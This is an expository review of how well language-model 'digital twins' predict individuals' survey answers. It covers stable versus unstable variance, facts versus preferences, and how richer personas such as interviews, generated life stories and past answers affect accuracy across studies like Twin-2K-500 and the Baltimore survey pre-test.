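
The 61% of the variance that is stable may not all be preference. Political scientists have argued for decades about what survey answers measure, mostly because the answers change so often. In a 1980 American panel, people were asked twice, six months apart, whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia and whether government should provide fewer services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

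Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful opinion on the issue and politely pick an option almost at random. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague questions measure them badly. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) rejected both views. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations about most issues and answer based on whichever ones come to mind when they are asked. One of their examples is a man who resents the undeserving rich and is also angry at "welfare cheats". Whether he favours a guaranteed income depends on which of these he is thinking about.

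These theories differ on how well a perfect twin could predict people. If Converse is right, it should predict some people almost perfectly and others not at all. Under the simplest version of Zaller and Feldman's theory, nearly everyone is partly predictable. Suppose someone has seven reasons to support a policy and three to oppose it, and answers according to whichever comes to mind. They will say yes 70% of the time and give the same answer on two occasions 58% of the time. Their stable preference is a leaning rather than a settled opinion, so even a twin that knew all ten reasons would be right at most 70% of the time.

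Zaller and Feldman's theory also suggests that part of the stable signal comes from how a question is asked. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73% would when the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Twin-2K-500 repeated its questions in the same wording and kept people in the same experimental condition, so a consistent reaction to the wording counts as stable signal. For example, a participant might reliably prefer a gamble when the question describes the outcomes as losses, but reliably choose differently under another description. To tell a preference from a reaction to the wording, researchers would have to ask the same people differently worded versions of the same question.

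Answering habits are stable too. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which researchers call acquiescence. This would show up mainly in the person signal, which is small. But a habit of choosing the ends of the scale raises a person's answers on some items and lowers them on others, so it would show up in the person-by-item signal and look like strong opinions. Models may well miss such habits. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite earlier work that found language models don't show human-like response biases, including acquiescence.

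Convictions can end up in the person-by-item signal for the same reason. A consistent left-winger supports some policies and opposes others, so their average deviation may be close to zero. The person-by-item signal therefore contains more than unpredictable quirks, and it matters how much of it follows a pattern that a model could learn.

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimated the split between stable preferences and noise for political opinions, without using a language model. It used a survey in which 513 Americans answered questions about 13 policies in early January 2014 and again in late February. A person's position on a single left–right dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in answers. Another 42% was idiosyncratic, meaning stable but not predicted by that position, and 45% was unstable.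 Views on marijuana and immigration, for example, were quite stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's left–right position. Adding a second ideological dimension raised the predictable share to 24%.

The stable total, about 55%, is close to the 61.2% in Twin-2K-500, which is reassuring given how different the questions and the statistical model were. The split within that total also helps explain why twins do badly. A model that reads a persona, places the person on the political spectrum and answers accordingly would miss most of the stable preferences of ordinary people. The same strategy would simulate politicians well, because on the issues that the survey also put to state legislators, ideology explained 55% of the variation among legislators, compared with 15% among the public.

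Neither dataset shows how long these answers last. Because people answered only twice, a real change of mind counts as noise, which makes the stable share look too small. Memory can make it look too large, since people who remember what they ticked a month ago may tick it again. More waves would help separate real change from noise, because if opinions drift, answers from adjacent waves should agree more than answers from distant ones. The 61.2% applies to a gap of about four weeks, and a twin built to predict someone's answers a year from now may have a lower ceiling.

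The 2025 book *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* gives better evidence that the idiosyncratic part is more than wording and habit. It uses surveys that followed the same British respondents over time, and finds that people develop meaningful opinions on different sets of issues, often in combinations that no ideology would predict. These opinions significantly shape their political choices, which a habit of ticking the ends of a scale would be unlikely to do.

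## Are facts about people easier to predict than their preferences?

The German panel twins, which mostly had to predict people's circumstances, did much better than the twins in Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies, which mostly had to predict opinions and choices. On average, models may well predict facts about people better than their preferences. But they predict some facts very badly and some opinions fairly well, which suggests that it matters more whether the persona contains something related to the question.

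### Three different tasks

Some survey questions are about facts, such as the respondent's occupation, their household size or how often they take the bus. Others test what the respondent knows, and others are about what they like, value or feel. Answers to factual and knowledge questions can both be checked, but the two types pose very different problems for a model.

Facts about a person constrain one another. Someone who has drawn a pension for ten years is unlikely to be an apprentice, and someone with three grandchildren has at least one child. A model trained on a lot of text about how lives usually go can often infer a missing fact from the others.

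A knowledge question requires the model to predict people's mistakes. Suppose 40 out of 100 people can answer a question correctly, and a model gives the correct answer for all 100. It matches 40 people and misses 60, without distinguishing between the two groups. Better general knowledge doesn't help and may even hurt, because the model has to avoid giving an answer that it could easily give.

A preference often fits many biographies. Two nurses of the same age, town and politics can disagree about very spicy food, and neither answer would make the rest of the biography less plausible.

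Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, place objective and subjective questions on a single scale. They imagine putting the same question to one person many times under comparable conditions. If the person chooses option $k$ out of $K$ with probability $p_k$, the subjectivity of the question for that person is

$$s = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

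The score is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 1 for someone who is equally likely to choose any option. For a yes/no question, a person who says yes 70% of the time scores 0.88.

The score measures how much a person's own answers vary. A model faces a second source of uncertainty, because the persona leaves things out. Write $A$ for the answer, $P$ for everything about the person and $U$ for the persona, which is a part of $P$. Then

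$$H(A \mid U) = H(A \mid P) + I(A; P \mid U)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the persona. The first term on the right is the person's own inconsistency, and the second is the relevant information that the persona omits. People consistently give the same answer when asked whether they have a sister, so the first term is almost zero. But if the persona never mentions siblings, the second term is large and the model has to guess. A fact can therefore be harder to predict than a preference that the persona reveals.

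### Facts that other facts give away

The German panel is also a good test of how far facts constrain each other. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of 52,485 participants and tested it on 13,121 others. Each history is a dated list of events such as starting a job, marrying, having a child or receiving a diagnosis. The study cut each history off at various points and had the model predict which of 20 types of event came next and at what age.

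The model named the right type of event 61.6% of the time. The best statistical baseline, a standard decision-tree method called XGBoost trained on the same people, reached 58.2%, and logistic regression reached 52.9%. No baseline always named the most common event, so we don't know how accurate that would be.

The language model's lead was much larger when the age also had to be exactly right, with 35.3% of its predictions correct compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. Part of this lead may come from training XGBoost to minimise squared error, which leads it to predict an average age. If someone's next event is equally likely to happen at 30 or at 34, XGBoost will predict 32, which is certain to be wrong, while a model that names either likely year will be right half the time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the language model's ages were also closer on average when it got the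 type of event right (1.15 years off, compared with 1.78).

Liu and colleagues then deleted one event from each history without marking the gap and asked the model what was missing. It named the right type of event 83.0% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied enormously.

| Deleted event | Share identified correctly |
|---|---|
| End of military service | 100% |
| End of a job | 99% |
| Birth of a child | 74% |
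| Divorce | 50% |
| Medical diagnosis | 27% |
| Becoming widowed | 25% |
| Being single | 15% |

Every row is a fact about a person. Military service that starts has to end, so a history that includes only the start is obviously missing something, whereas a history with a diagnosis removed still reads like a normal life.

The same model also estimated people's life satisfaction from their life events. Its average estimates were too high throughout, but they fell after a diagnosis, as the real scores did. Liu and colleagues don't report how well it predicted any individual's satisfaction, so we can't tell from their study whether feelings are harder to predict than events in the same people.

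### Behaviours and attitudes in Baltimore

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviours and attitudes within the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. The aim was to help survey designers choose between draft questions before paying to field them.

Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a persona for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, containing that person's profile and earlier answers, covering 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions planned for 2026. They registered its predictions on 8 July 2026, before fieldwork began, so the model can't have memorised the residents' answers. Later, 1,161 residents answered the same questions.

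The 2026 survey drew a new sample of residents, so the study can't show whether the model predicted any particular person. It tests whether the model put the questions in the right order by their average answer. Bafna and colleagues converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, ranked the questions by predicted average and by actual average, and calculated the rank correlation. Without ties, this is

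$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between question $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of questions.

Across all 22 questions, ρ was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.90. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98, so noise in the human averages explains almost none of the model's error. The predicted average was within 0.10 of the actual one for 14 of the questions.

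Two baselines used only the 2025 human answers. One predicted that a new question would have the same average as the old question with the most similar wording, and reached 0.22. The other used the average of all old questions on the same broad topic and reached 0.19. The model easily beat both, but they were weak baselines. The first, for example, matched questions about driving and cycling with one about religious attendance.

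The 0.71 also depends on a correction. The code used for the registered predictions had discarded some valid answers to four questions. Bafna and colleagues restored them from the stored responses without generating new ones or using any 2026 data. With the predictions as registered, ρ was 0.62.

They then split the questions into nine about behaviours and experiences, such as travel and opening windows, and 13 about attitudes and perceptions. The model ranked the behaviour questions more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.63 for the attitude questions. Of the nine behaviour questions, it put five in the correct position. The question about walking was three places out, two about windows were two places out, and another about windows was one place out. The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/(9 × 80) = 0.85.

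This is weak evidence that behaviours are easier to predict. Bafna and colleagues did not preregister the split and give no interval for either figure. A standard approximation gives 95% ranges of roughly 0.4 to 0.97 for behaviours and 0.1 to 0.9 for attitudes, which largely overlap. The predicted averages were also about equally accurate, off by 0.10 for behaviours and 0.12 for attitudes.

The result also depends on how the questions are classified. The attitude group includes a question about how many neighbours people know by name, which is a fact about them. Moving that question to the behaviour group changes the figures to roughly 0.8 and 0.67. The attitude group also includes three questions about moving house. Leaving out all four questions raises the figure for attitudes to about 0.79, though this is probably too high, since one of the four asks where people would prefer to live in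 three years.

The model did better on attitudes than on behaviours in another test, in which Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by how much Black and White residents differed in their answers. It scored 0.80 for attitudes and 0.41 for behaviours.

Some of the model's worst errors were about plain facts. It predicted that residents walk a few times a week, when the average answer was closer to a few times a month. It also predicted that 64% had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but the actual figure was 37.5%. Each persona included that person's 2025 answer to the window question, and every simulated respondent repeated it. Whether someone opens a window on a given day presumably depends more on the weather than on anything in their biography.

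### Predicting what people don't know

In the Baltimore study, the model also predicted one preference far better than it predicted knowledge. The survey listed 11 neighbourhoods and asked residents which ones they would seriously consider living in, which they would never consider and which they knew nothing about. Bafna and colleagues ranked the neighbourhoods by the share of people who chose each.

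The rank correlation between the predicted and actual shares was 0.90 for "seriously consider" and 0.51 for "never consider". For "know nothing about", it was −0.36, so the model's ranking was, if anything, reversed. Eleven neighbourhoods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the model also made a large error on a single neighbourhood. It predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, when 56% said they didn't know it.

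Bafna and colleagues suggest that models may tend to give a substantive answer rather than admit ignorance, and they note that Pew Research Center found the same excess knowledge on factual questions. A larger model won't necessarily fix this. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, cites earlier findings that larger models may match people better in some ways but exaggerate other distortions, such as being too accurate with numbers.

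### Feelings about one's own life

Well-being is a harder test of the idea that a biography reveals what a person is like, because circumstances such as income and health affect well-being but don't fully determine it. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four leading models written profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, covering attitudes and psychological traits as well as demographics. The researchers compared the models' well-being predictions with people's own reports, and with regressions they had fitted to the survey's well-being answers.

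The models linked well-being to income and health in plausible ways, but they consistently predicted worse than the regressions. The regressions had the same advantage as Chen and colleagues' lookup tables, but their lead still shows that the profiles contained information about well-being that the models didn't fully use, so the shortfall can't be due entirely to feelings being unpredictable.

The models' errors were largest for countries that Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe as underrepresented. In a preregistered experiment, they found that the models relied on superficial associations between words, which led to predictable errors in unfamiliar contexts. Adding contextual information reduced these errors but didn't remove them. The researchers did not have the models predict facts about the same 64,000 people, so the study shows that models predict well-being imperfectly, but not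 that they predict facts better.

### Opinions that a persona does predict

The strongest evidence against a simple contrast between facts and preferences comes from the Twin-2K-500 retest. Participants said how strongly they supported each of ten policies and estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. Ahn and colleagues analysed these two sets separately from the other 29 items. For each set, the table shows the person-by-item signal as a percentage of the variance in people's deviations from the item means.

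| Questions | Stable signal | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 29 other items | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the stable signal in people's own policy opinions but less than 1% of that in the 29 other items. Noise can't explain the difference, because the other items had almost as much stable signal. The result also suggests that models aren't bad at predicting everything that involves values, since support for policies should then have been among the hardest things to predict.

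The obvious explanation is that party and ideology organise people's opinions about policy. A persona that reveals someone's politics also reveals something about their views on taxes or immigration, even if it never mentions either. The GPT-3 predictions from the 2016 election survey fit this explanation, since they tracked party and ideology fairly well but had almost no relation to patriotism. Ahn and colleagues did not test the explanation, though, and they say they can't tell from their comparison whether the persona lacks the necessary information or the model fails to use it.

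Even on policy questions, the twins missed about three-quarters of the stable variation in people's answers. We should expect this if the twins rely mainly on ideology, because Lauderdale and colleagues found that left–right position accounts for a minority of the stable variation in Americans' policy opinions.

The middle row of the table also doesn't fit a simple contrast between facts and preferences. The share of the public that supports a policy is a fact that pollsters can check, but the twins predicted people's beliefs about it much worse than they predicted people's own opinions. The answer format may explain some of this gap, because people gave their own opinion on a five-point scale and their estimate on a slider from 0 to 100. But it also seems that a persona would rarely reveal what someone believes about public opinion.

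Most of the 29 other items come from the experiments on judgement, so they are not a sample of tastes. The comparison shows that answers to some value-laden questions are partly predictable, but not how predictable people's tastes in food, music or clothes would be.

### Is the dividing line fact against value?

How well a model predicts an answer may depend less on whether the item is a fact or a preference than on whether the persona contains something closely related to it. This would explain why a model can spot a missing end to military service but not a missing diagnosis, and why it does better on policy than on other questions. It also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the full persona predicted people's feeling of lacking control far better than demographics did. That feeling is highly subjective, but the full persona included many personality questions, some of which probably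 measured something similar.

A detailed persona doesn't help much when its contents are unrelated to the question. The Baltimore personas drew on hundreds of answers, but when Bafna and colleagues checked whether the model could predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, the rank correlation was only 0.08. Most of the questions were about local matters such as businesses, windows and travel, where the two groups barely differed. Even the rankings from two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35, so there was little consistent difference for any model to predict.

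If a model can predict a person's answers mainly from their answers to related questions, it may need very little understanding of the person. Earlier survey research proposed that similarity in meaning between questions makes people's answers predictable, and *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) raises the possibility that simulated respondents rely only on this similarity. Someone who says they worry about new technology will probably also say they worry about driverless cars, and a program that only measures how similar the questions are could predict that. The Baltimore result gives some reason to doubt that simulated respondents use nothing else, because GPT-4.1 ranked the average answers far better than the wording baseline did. But that baseline compared words rather than meanings, and the result covers average answers rather than individual ones.

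This explanation is circular if we call an item "related" whenever a language model predicts it well. A regression fitted to other people's answers gives a reasonable measure of relatedness that doesn't depend on the language model. If the regression can predict an item from the information in the persona, the persona contains something relevant. On the Twin-2K-500 items as a whole, such a regression did much better than the twins, so the records contained at least some relevant information that the twins did not use. Ahn and colleagues don't report the regression's results separately for the policy questions and the other 29 items, so we can't tell whether the twins did badly on those 29 because the records contained nothing useful about them.

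A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would ask the same people about facts and preferences, then compare facts and preferences that a regression can predict equally well from the persona. If models still predicted the facts better, something about preferences themselves would make them harder for the models to predict.

Facts would probably still be easier to predict in practice, even if the test found no difference. Most of what researchers can easily record about a person is factual, and facts about work, family and age constrain many other facts. Tastes seem to be linked mainly to similar tastes. The best clue to whether someone likes very spicy food is probably what else they like to eat, which few surveys ask about.

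## Does a fuller biography help?

Putting more information in the persona usually helps, but by much less than the amount added would suggest. Researchers have tried personas ranging from a line of demographics to a two-hour interview to give the model something that bears on the question.

The 19 new twin studies allow a direct comparison of personas because the people, the questions and the model (GPT-4.1) stay the same. Ahn and colleagues calculated a de-meaned R² of 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record of each participant's earlier surveys. A handful of demographic traits therefore explained about half as much of the variation between individuals as the full record, which added hundreds of answers.

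A list of survey answers isn't much like a biography, though. We know our friends mostly through stories about them, and a life story might reveal values that a questionnaire misses.

### Stories about a life

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports the closest test of whether a model can infer people's values from their life stories. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions designed to draw out concrete stories, then three to five follow-ups tailored to the person's answers. Each participant also answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or which of two obligations to honour. GPT-5 then read each transcript and predicted that person's choices.

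| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority answer of the other participants | 40.7% |
| GPT-5, no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5, ten core answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5, full transcript | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, summary of the interview | 38.8% |

The interview made no detectable difference. With only 46 people, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three points. Tailored follow-ups did no better than four fixed questions that 26 of the participants also answered.

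To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage, failed to combine several passages, or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right one.

The auditing model had access to the correct answers, which could have influenced what it counted as evidence. So it also judged every combination of person and dilemma without seeing the answer or the prediction. It found relevant material in 52% of the 782 cases, but only nine contained an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Someone might describe themselves as loyal, for example, without saying whether they would lie to protect a friend. In the cases with relevant material, the option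 it favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the majority answer matched it 48% of the time.

No human checked the audit, although a second model from a different company largely agreed with it. Participants also answered each dilemma only once, so some of the 85% may be noise that no transcript could predict.

Gulaya (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Beyond Recall*, which uses the autobiographies of 14 historical figures. One model described how each author reasoned, based on the first half of the book, and this description helped another model predict the author's responses to situations in the second half. It helped most on questions that required interpretation rather than recall. But Gulaya develops the software that writes these descriptions, and language models scored the predictions. The second half of an autobiography also continues the same story in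 the same voice, so it is easier to predict than responses to an unrelated survey.

### Two hours of interview

Unlike the dilemma study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) supports using rich personas, and it is the best-known evidence for them. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, race, education, politics and other respects. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for two hours, following a script sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, a large interview study. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript in the model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

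Participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The simulated respondents matched their participants' answers 68.85% of the time, and the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The study's headline figure of 85% is the average, across participants, of the simulated respondent's accuracy divided by the participant's own consistency.

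The Twin-2K-500 reanalysis showed that simulated respondents can reach a high share of retest accuracy with little information about the individual, and the main results compare the 85% with random guessing (27% raw accuracy) rather than with the majority answer. The comparison between personas is more informative. Simulated respondents given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% of retest accuracy, and those given a short paragraph the participant had written reached 70%. Raw accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher with the interview than with demographics. All the simulated respondents answered the same questions, so a difference that large would be hard to explain without information about individuals.

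One likely reason an interview helped so much here, and not at all with the dilemmas, is that this interview covered some of the same topics as the survey. The script covered people's life stories, but also their views on current issues, including how they had responded to the increased focus on race and policing. The General Social Survey covers race relations, public policy, gender roles and religion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some interview questions overlap with the survey in theme, though none repeats a survey question. The survey also covers people's backgrounds and behaviour, and the 85% figure combines those questions with the ones about attitudes. Because of this and the overlap in themes, the figure doesn't measure how accurately a model can infer opinions from a life story.

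The results on other tasks fit this explanation. Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interview script didn't cover anything like these games, and the interview gave no significant advantage over demographics in predicting how much people gave or kept. It did improve predictions of personality scores, even though the script didn't ask about personality directly. The dilemma study found something similar on one of its two personality measures: adding the follow-up answers raised the share of people whose Myers–Briggs type was among the model's two guesses from 33% to 54%. (Scores on the Big Five traits, which psychologists take more seriously, barely improved.)

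Most of the benefit of the interviews came from a fairly small amount of text. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, relative accuracy fell only from 85% to 79%, well above the 71% for demographics. We would expect this if the interview mainly conveys a few broad things that come up repeatedly, such as someone's politics or religiosity.

Park and colleagues conclude that interviews are more effective than survey answers, because personas built from participants' answers to surveys, personality questions and games reached only 76%. That comparison slightly favours the interview. To stop the model from finding near-copies of the answer, they removed everything in the target question's category from the survey persona but left the interview intact, including any passages on the same topic.

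### What a summary loses

Long transcripts are expensive to process, so many systems have a model condense them first. Park and colleagues found that bullet-point summaries reduced accuracy only slightly, with relative accuracy at 83%. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how the summary should be written. They used 194 product-research interviews with 188 people and had a model predict what each person said later in the same interview. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for how well its content matched the real answer.

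Giving the model the earlier conversation and the person's answers to the recruitment questions raised the score by 0.06 to 0.09 over the question alone. In a separate experiment, a summary of about 100 words that kept concrete facts scored 0.264, while a summary of the person's general traits scored 0.248. The full, unedited record scored 0.025 higher than the concrete summary.

The full record was also about three times as long as the summary, so Qin and colleagues tried replacing the summary with the same length of the person's own sentences, choosing those that shared the most words with the question. On 500 new people, this beat the summary by 0.013, but keeping the most recent part of the conversation worked about as well. These differences are small and the scores come from a model, but they suggest that reducing a person to a list of traits loses some of the details that help with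 prediction.

### Life stories that a model makes up

Most survey datasets contain no interviews, so some researchers have models write the biographies. The best-known method is Anthology, which Suhong Moon and colleagues introduced in 2024. They give a base model an open-ended prompt such as "Tell me about yourself," and the model writes a first-person life story. Repeating this thousands of times produces a large pool of invented people.

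The stories don't come with tidy demographic labels. The researchers therefore ask a model to answer demographic questions as the narrator of each story, and record the probability of every answer. They can then match stories to real survey respondents. If respondent $i$ has traits $t_{i1}, \dots, t_{ik}$, the weight of a match with story $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

where $d_{jl}$ is the narrator's trait $l$. Suppose a story's narrator is 80% likely to be in the respondent's age group and 50% likely to share their party. The weight is then 0.4. The researchers either give each respondent the best-matching story or find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total weight. Finally, the model reads the story and answers the survey as its narrator.

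In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) turned this method into a public website with about 35,000 stories. They checked it against three Pew Research polls using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human distribution, so lower is better. The ranges cover two ways of wording the demographic list and two ways of matching the stories.

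| Pew poll | Demographic list | Generated life stories | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.235–0.258 | 0.147–0.160 | 0.057 |
| Political typology | 0.346–0.392 | 0.218–0.251 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.180–0.277 | 0.139–0.148 | 0.081 |

The stories brought the group's answers closer to the human distribution in every poll, though a considerable gap remained. Kang (2026) reports in *User Simulation via Language Models* that longer and more consistent stories also reproduce some differences between political groups, such as how much each party exaggerates the other's views.

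A story can match a respondent's age, sex and party, but its narrator's childhood, jobs and disappointments are invented. An invented bankruptcy may change the simulated answer about welfare, even though the real respondent never went bankrupt. Such details add variation unrelated to the respondent, much like the shuffled predictions for Anna, Ben, Carla and David. They can improve distributional fidelity, but they can't improve individual fidelity beyond what the matched traits provide.

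Some of the added variation isn't even a stable difference between the simulated people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured how consistently each simulated person would answer the same question twice. For simulated person $r$ and item $j$, with answer $x_{rj}$, they calculated

$$\text{reliability}_j = \frac{\text{Var}_r\left(E[x_{rj}]\right)}{\text{Var}_r\left(E[x_{rj}]\right) + E_r\left[\text{Var}(x_{rj})\right]}$$

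The numerator is the variation between people's average answers, and the second term in the denominator is the randomness in each person's answers. If every simulated person flipped a coin, their answers could have a realistic 50–50 split and a reliability of zero. The study compared simulated people with real people who had answered a survey twice, ten days apart. With backstories, instructions to be diverse or more random sampling, the people simulated by the study's main model, Qwen3.8-27B, were only 33% to 59% as reliable as the real ones.

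Bang and colleagues propose giving each persona a few lasting political leanings instead. They randomly assign a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and some departures from the party line, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate than most people with the same politics. Personas with less interest in politics get more departures, which fits research on real voters. The researchers then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match published results for each party.

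With Qwen on the same survey, this raised reliability to 95% of the human level, while the correlations between issues were about as realistic as with the less reliable methods. But the method draws the leanings at random, ignoring the real respondent's answers, so it makes the simulated electorate more believable without adding information about any particular voter.

### What people said before

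Earlier survey answers have the advantage of being true of the person. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used LISS, a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same households for years. Personas could use only answers from before 2023, and the models predicted answers from 2023 onwards.

The researchers ran the test in two directions, with 500 people in each. In one, the personas drew on one-off surveys and the models predicted answers to the panel's core questionnaires, which cover health, work, family, politics, religion and personality. In the other, the personas drew on the core questionnaires and the models predicted answers to one-off surveys. The table shows the share of answers GPT-5.4 got exactly right.

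| Persona | Core questionnaires | One-off surveys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 44.5% |
| 34 background variables | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Background and a written profile based on earlier answers | 52.1% | 45.5% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers most similar in meaning to the questions | 53.1% | 45.2% |

On the core questionnaires, using everything the researchers knew about a person raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and more than half of that gain came from background variables. The best of the 12 combinations of model and persona, using Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6%. On the one-off surveys, adding years of core answers raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by less than a point. Accuracy probably rose more on the core questionnaires because they include questions about family and work, which the background variables partly answer.

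Jia and colleagues compared topics mainly by how closely the simulated distributions matched the human ones. The match was closest for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. It was worst for personality and for social integration and leisure, where answers depend more on personal experience and how people see themselves. Politics and values came out near the top alongside household facts, which is more evidence against a simple divide between facts and preferences.

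They also trained a statistical model to identify which of about 133,000 individual predictions were correct. The most useful clue was how much people's answers to the question varied. Predictions were more often right for yes/no questions than for questions with many options. They were also more often right for people who usually gave common answers. Subjective questions and those with diverse answers were among the hardest to predict.

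This pattern may not reflect what the model understands about people, because always predicting the most common answer would produce much the same one. That strategy would be right 90% of the time on a question that splits 90–10, 40% of the time on one that splits 40–30–30, and most often for people with common opinions. Jia and colleagues left out a majority-answer baseline, so we can't tell whether 53.6% is better than guessing the most common answer to each question.

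Earlier answers helped much more in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, which used a large European survey of people over 50. Qwen 3 14B, a small open model, received either seven demographic facts about a person or about 175 of that person's answers, including those facts. The comparison also included a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) trained on other people's answers to the target question. The first three rows show correlations across people, and the others show weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is similar to accuracy but accounts for both missed answers and false predictions.

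| Question | Demographics | About 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Satisfaction with job | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Own rating of health | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Financial risk willing to take | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Compound interest calculation | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

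All but the last of these questions ask for a feeling, an expectation or a personal judgement, and the fuller record improved predictions for every one. The correlation of 0.49 for life satisfaction is far above the average of 0.197 in the 19 new twin studies.

The likely reason is that the researchers removed only the target question from each persona. When the model had to predict life satisfaction, the persona could still include the person's mood, health and ability to make ends meet. The researchers acknowledge that closely related questions may have improved the results. The Dutch one-off surveys covered more specialised topics, so the core questionnaires probably contained fewer questions closely related to them.

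### Missing information or unused information?

When a model with a full record of someone still fails to predict their answer, the record may lack the necessary information, or the model may fail to use what the record contains. Better interviews would help with the first problem, and better models might help with the second.

The regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the twins' records helps to separate the two explanations. It is a ridge regression, a version of ordinary linear regression that keeps its coefficients small so that it can handle many predictors without fitting noise. If $x_p$ lists person $p$'s recorded answers as numbers and $d_{pi}$ is that person's deviation from the mean on item $i$, the regression chooses the coefficients $\beta_i$ that minimise

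$$\sum_p \left(d_{pi} - x_p^{\top}\beta_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta_i\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly it penalises large coefficients. They then tested it on people whose answers it had not seen.

| De-meaned R² | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 19 new studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 15.35% |

The regression explained at least twice as much as the language model in both datasets, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

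But this doesn't show that the model made poor use of the record. The regression learned a separate set of coefficients for each item from hundreds of other people's answers to that item. The language model had to supply the equivalent of $\beta_i$ from its general knowledge. Suppose that people who describe themselves as tidy are slightly more willing to pay for a warranty. A regression can estimate this relationship from the data, whereas a language model could take the tidiness into account and still have no basis for connecting it with warranties. Ahn and colleagues present the regression as a reference for what the records contain, not as a competitor on equal terms.

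The regression shows that at least 10 of the roughly 56 points of stable variance that the twins missed in Twin-2K-500 were recoverable from the records. The other 46 might be missing from the records, or they might be there in a form that a linear regression with about 2,000 people can't detect, such as traits that matter only in combination.

The auditor of the dilemma interviews found no distinguishing evidence behind 85% of the errors, which seems to point to missing information as the cause. However, the auditor looked for passages that would change a careful reader's mind, whereas a regression can predict well by combining dozens of clues that are each too weak for a reader to notice. The study's 46 participants were too few to fit a regression and test whether the transcripts contained such clues.

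As personas get longer, the problem probably shifts from missing information toward the model's failure to use the information it has. Even a regression barely improved on ignoring the person when it had only the eleven-field profiles of Lithuanian employees, so most of the information needed was missing. A regression outperforms the language model when there are hundreds of answers per person, so a growing share of the problem is turning those answers into the right prediction.

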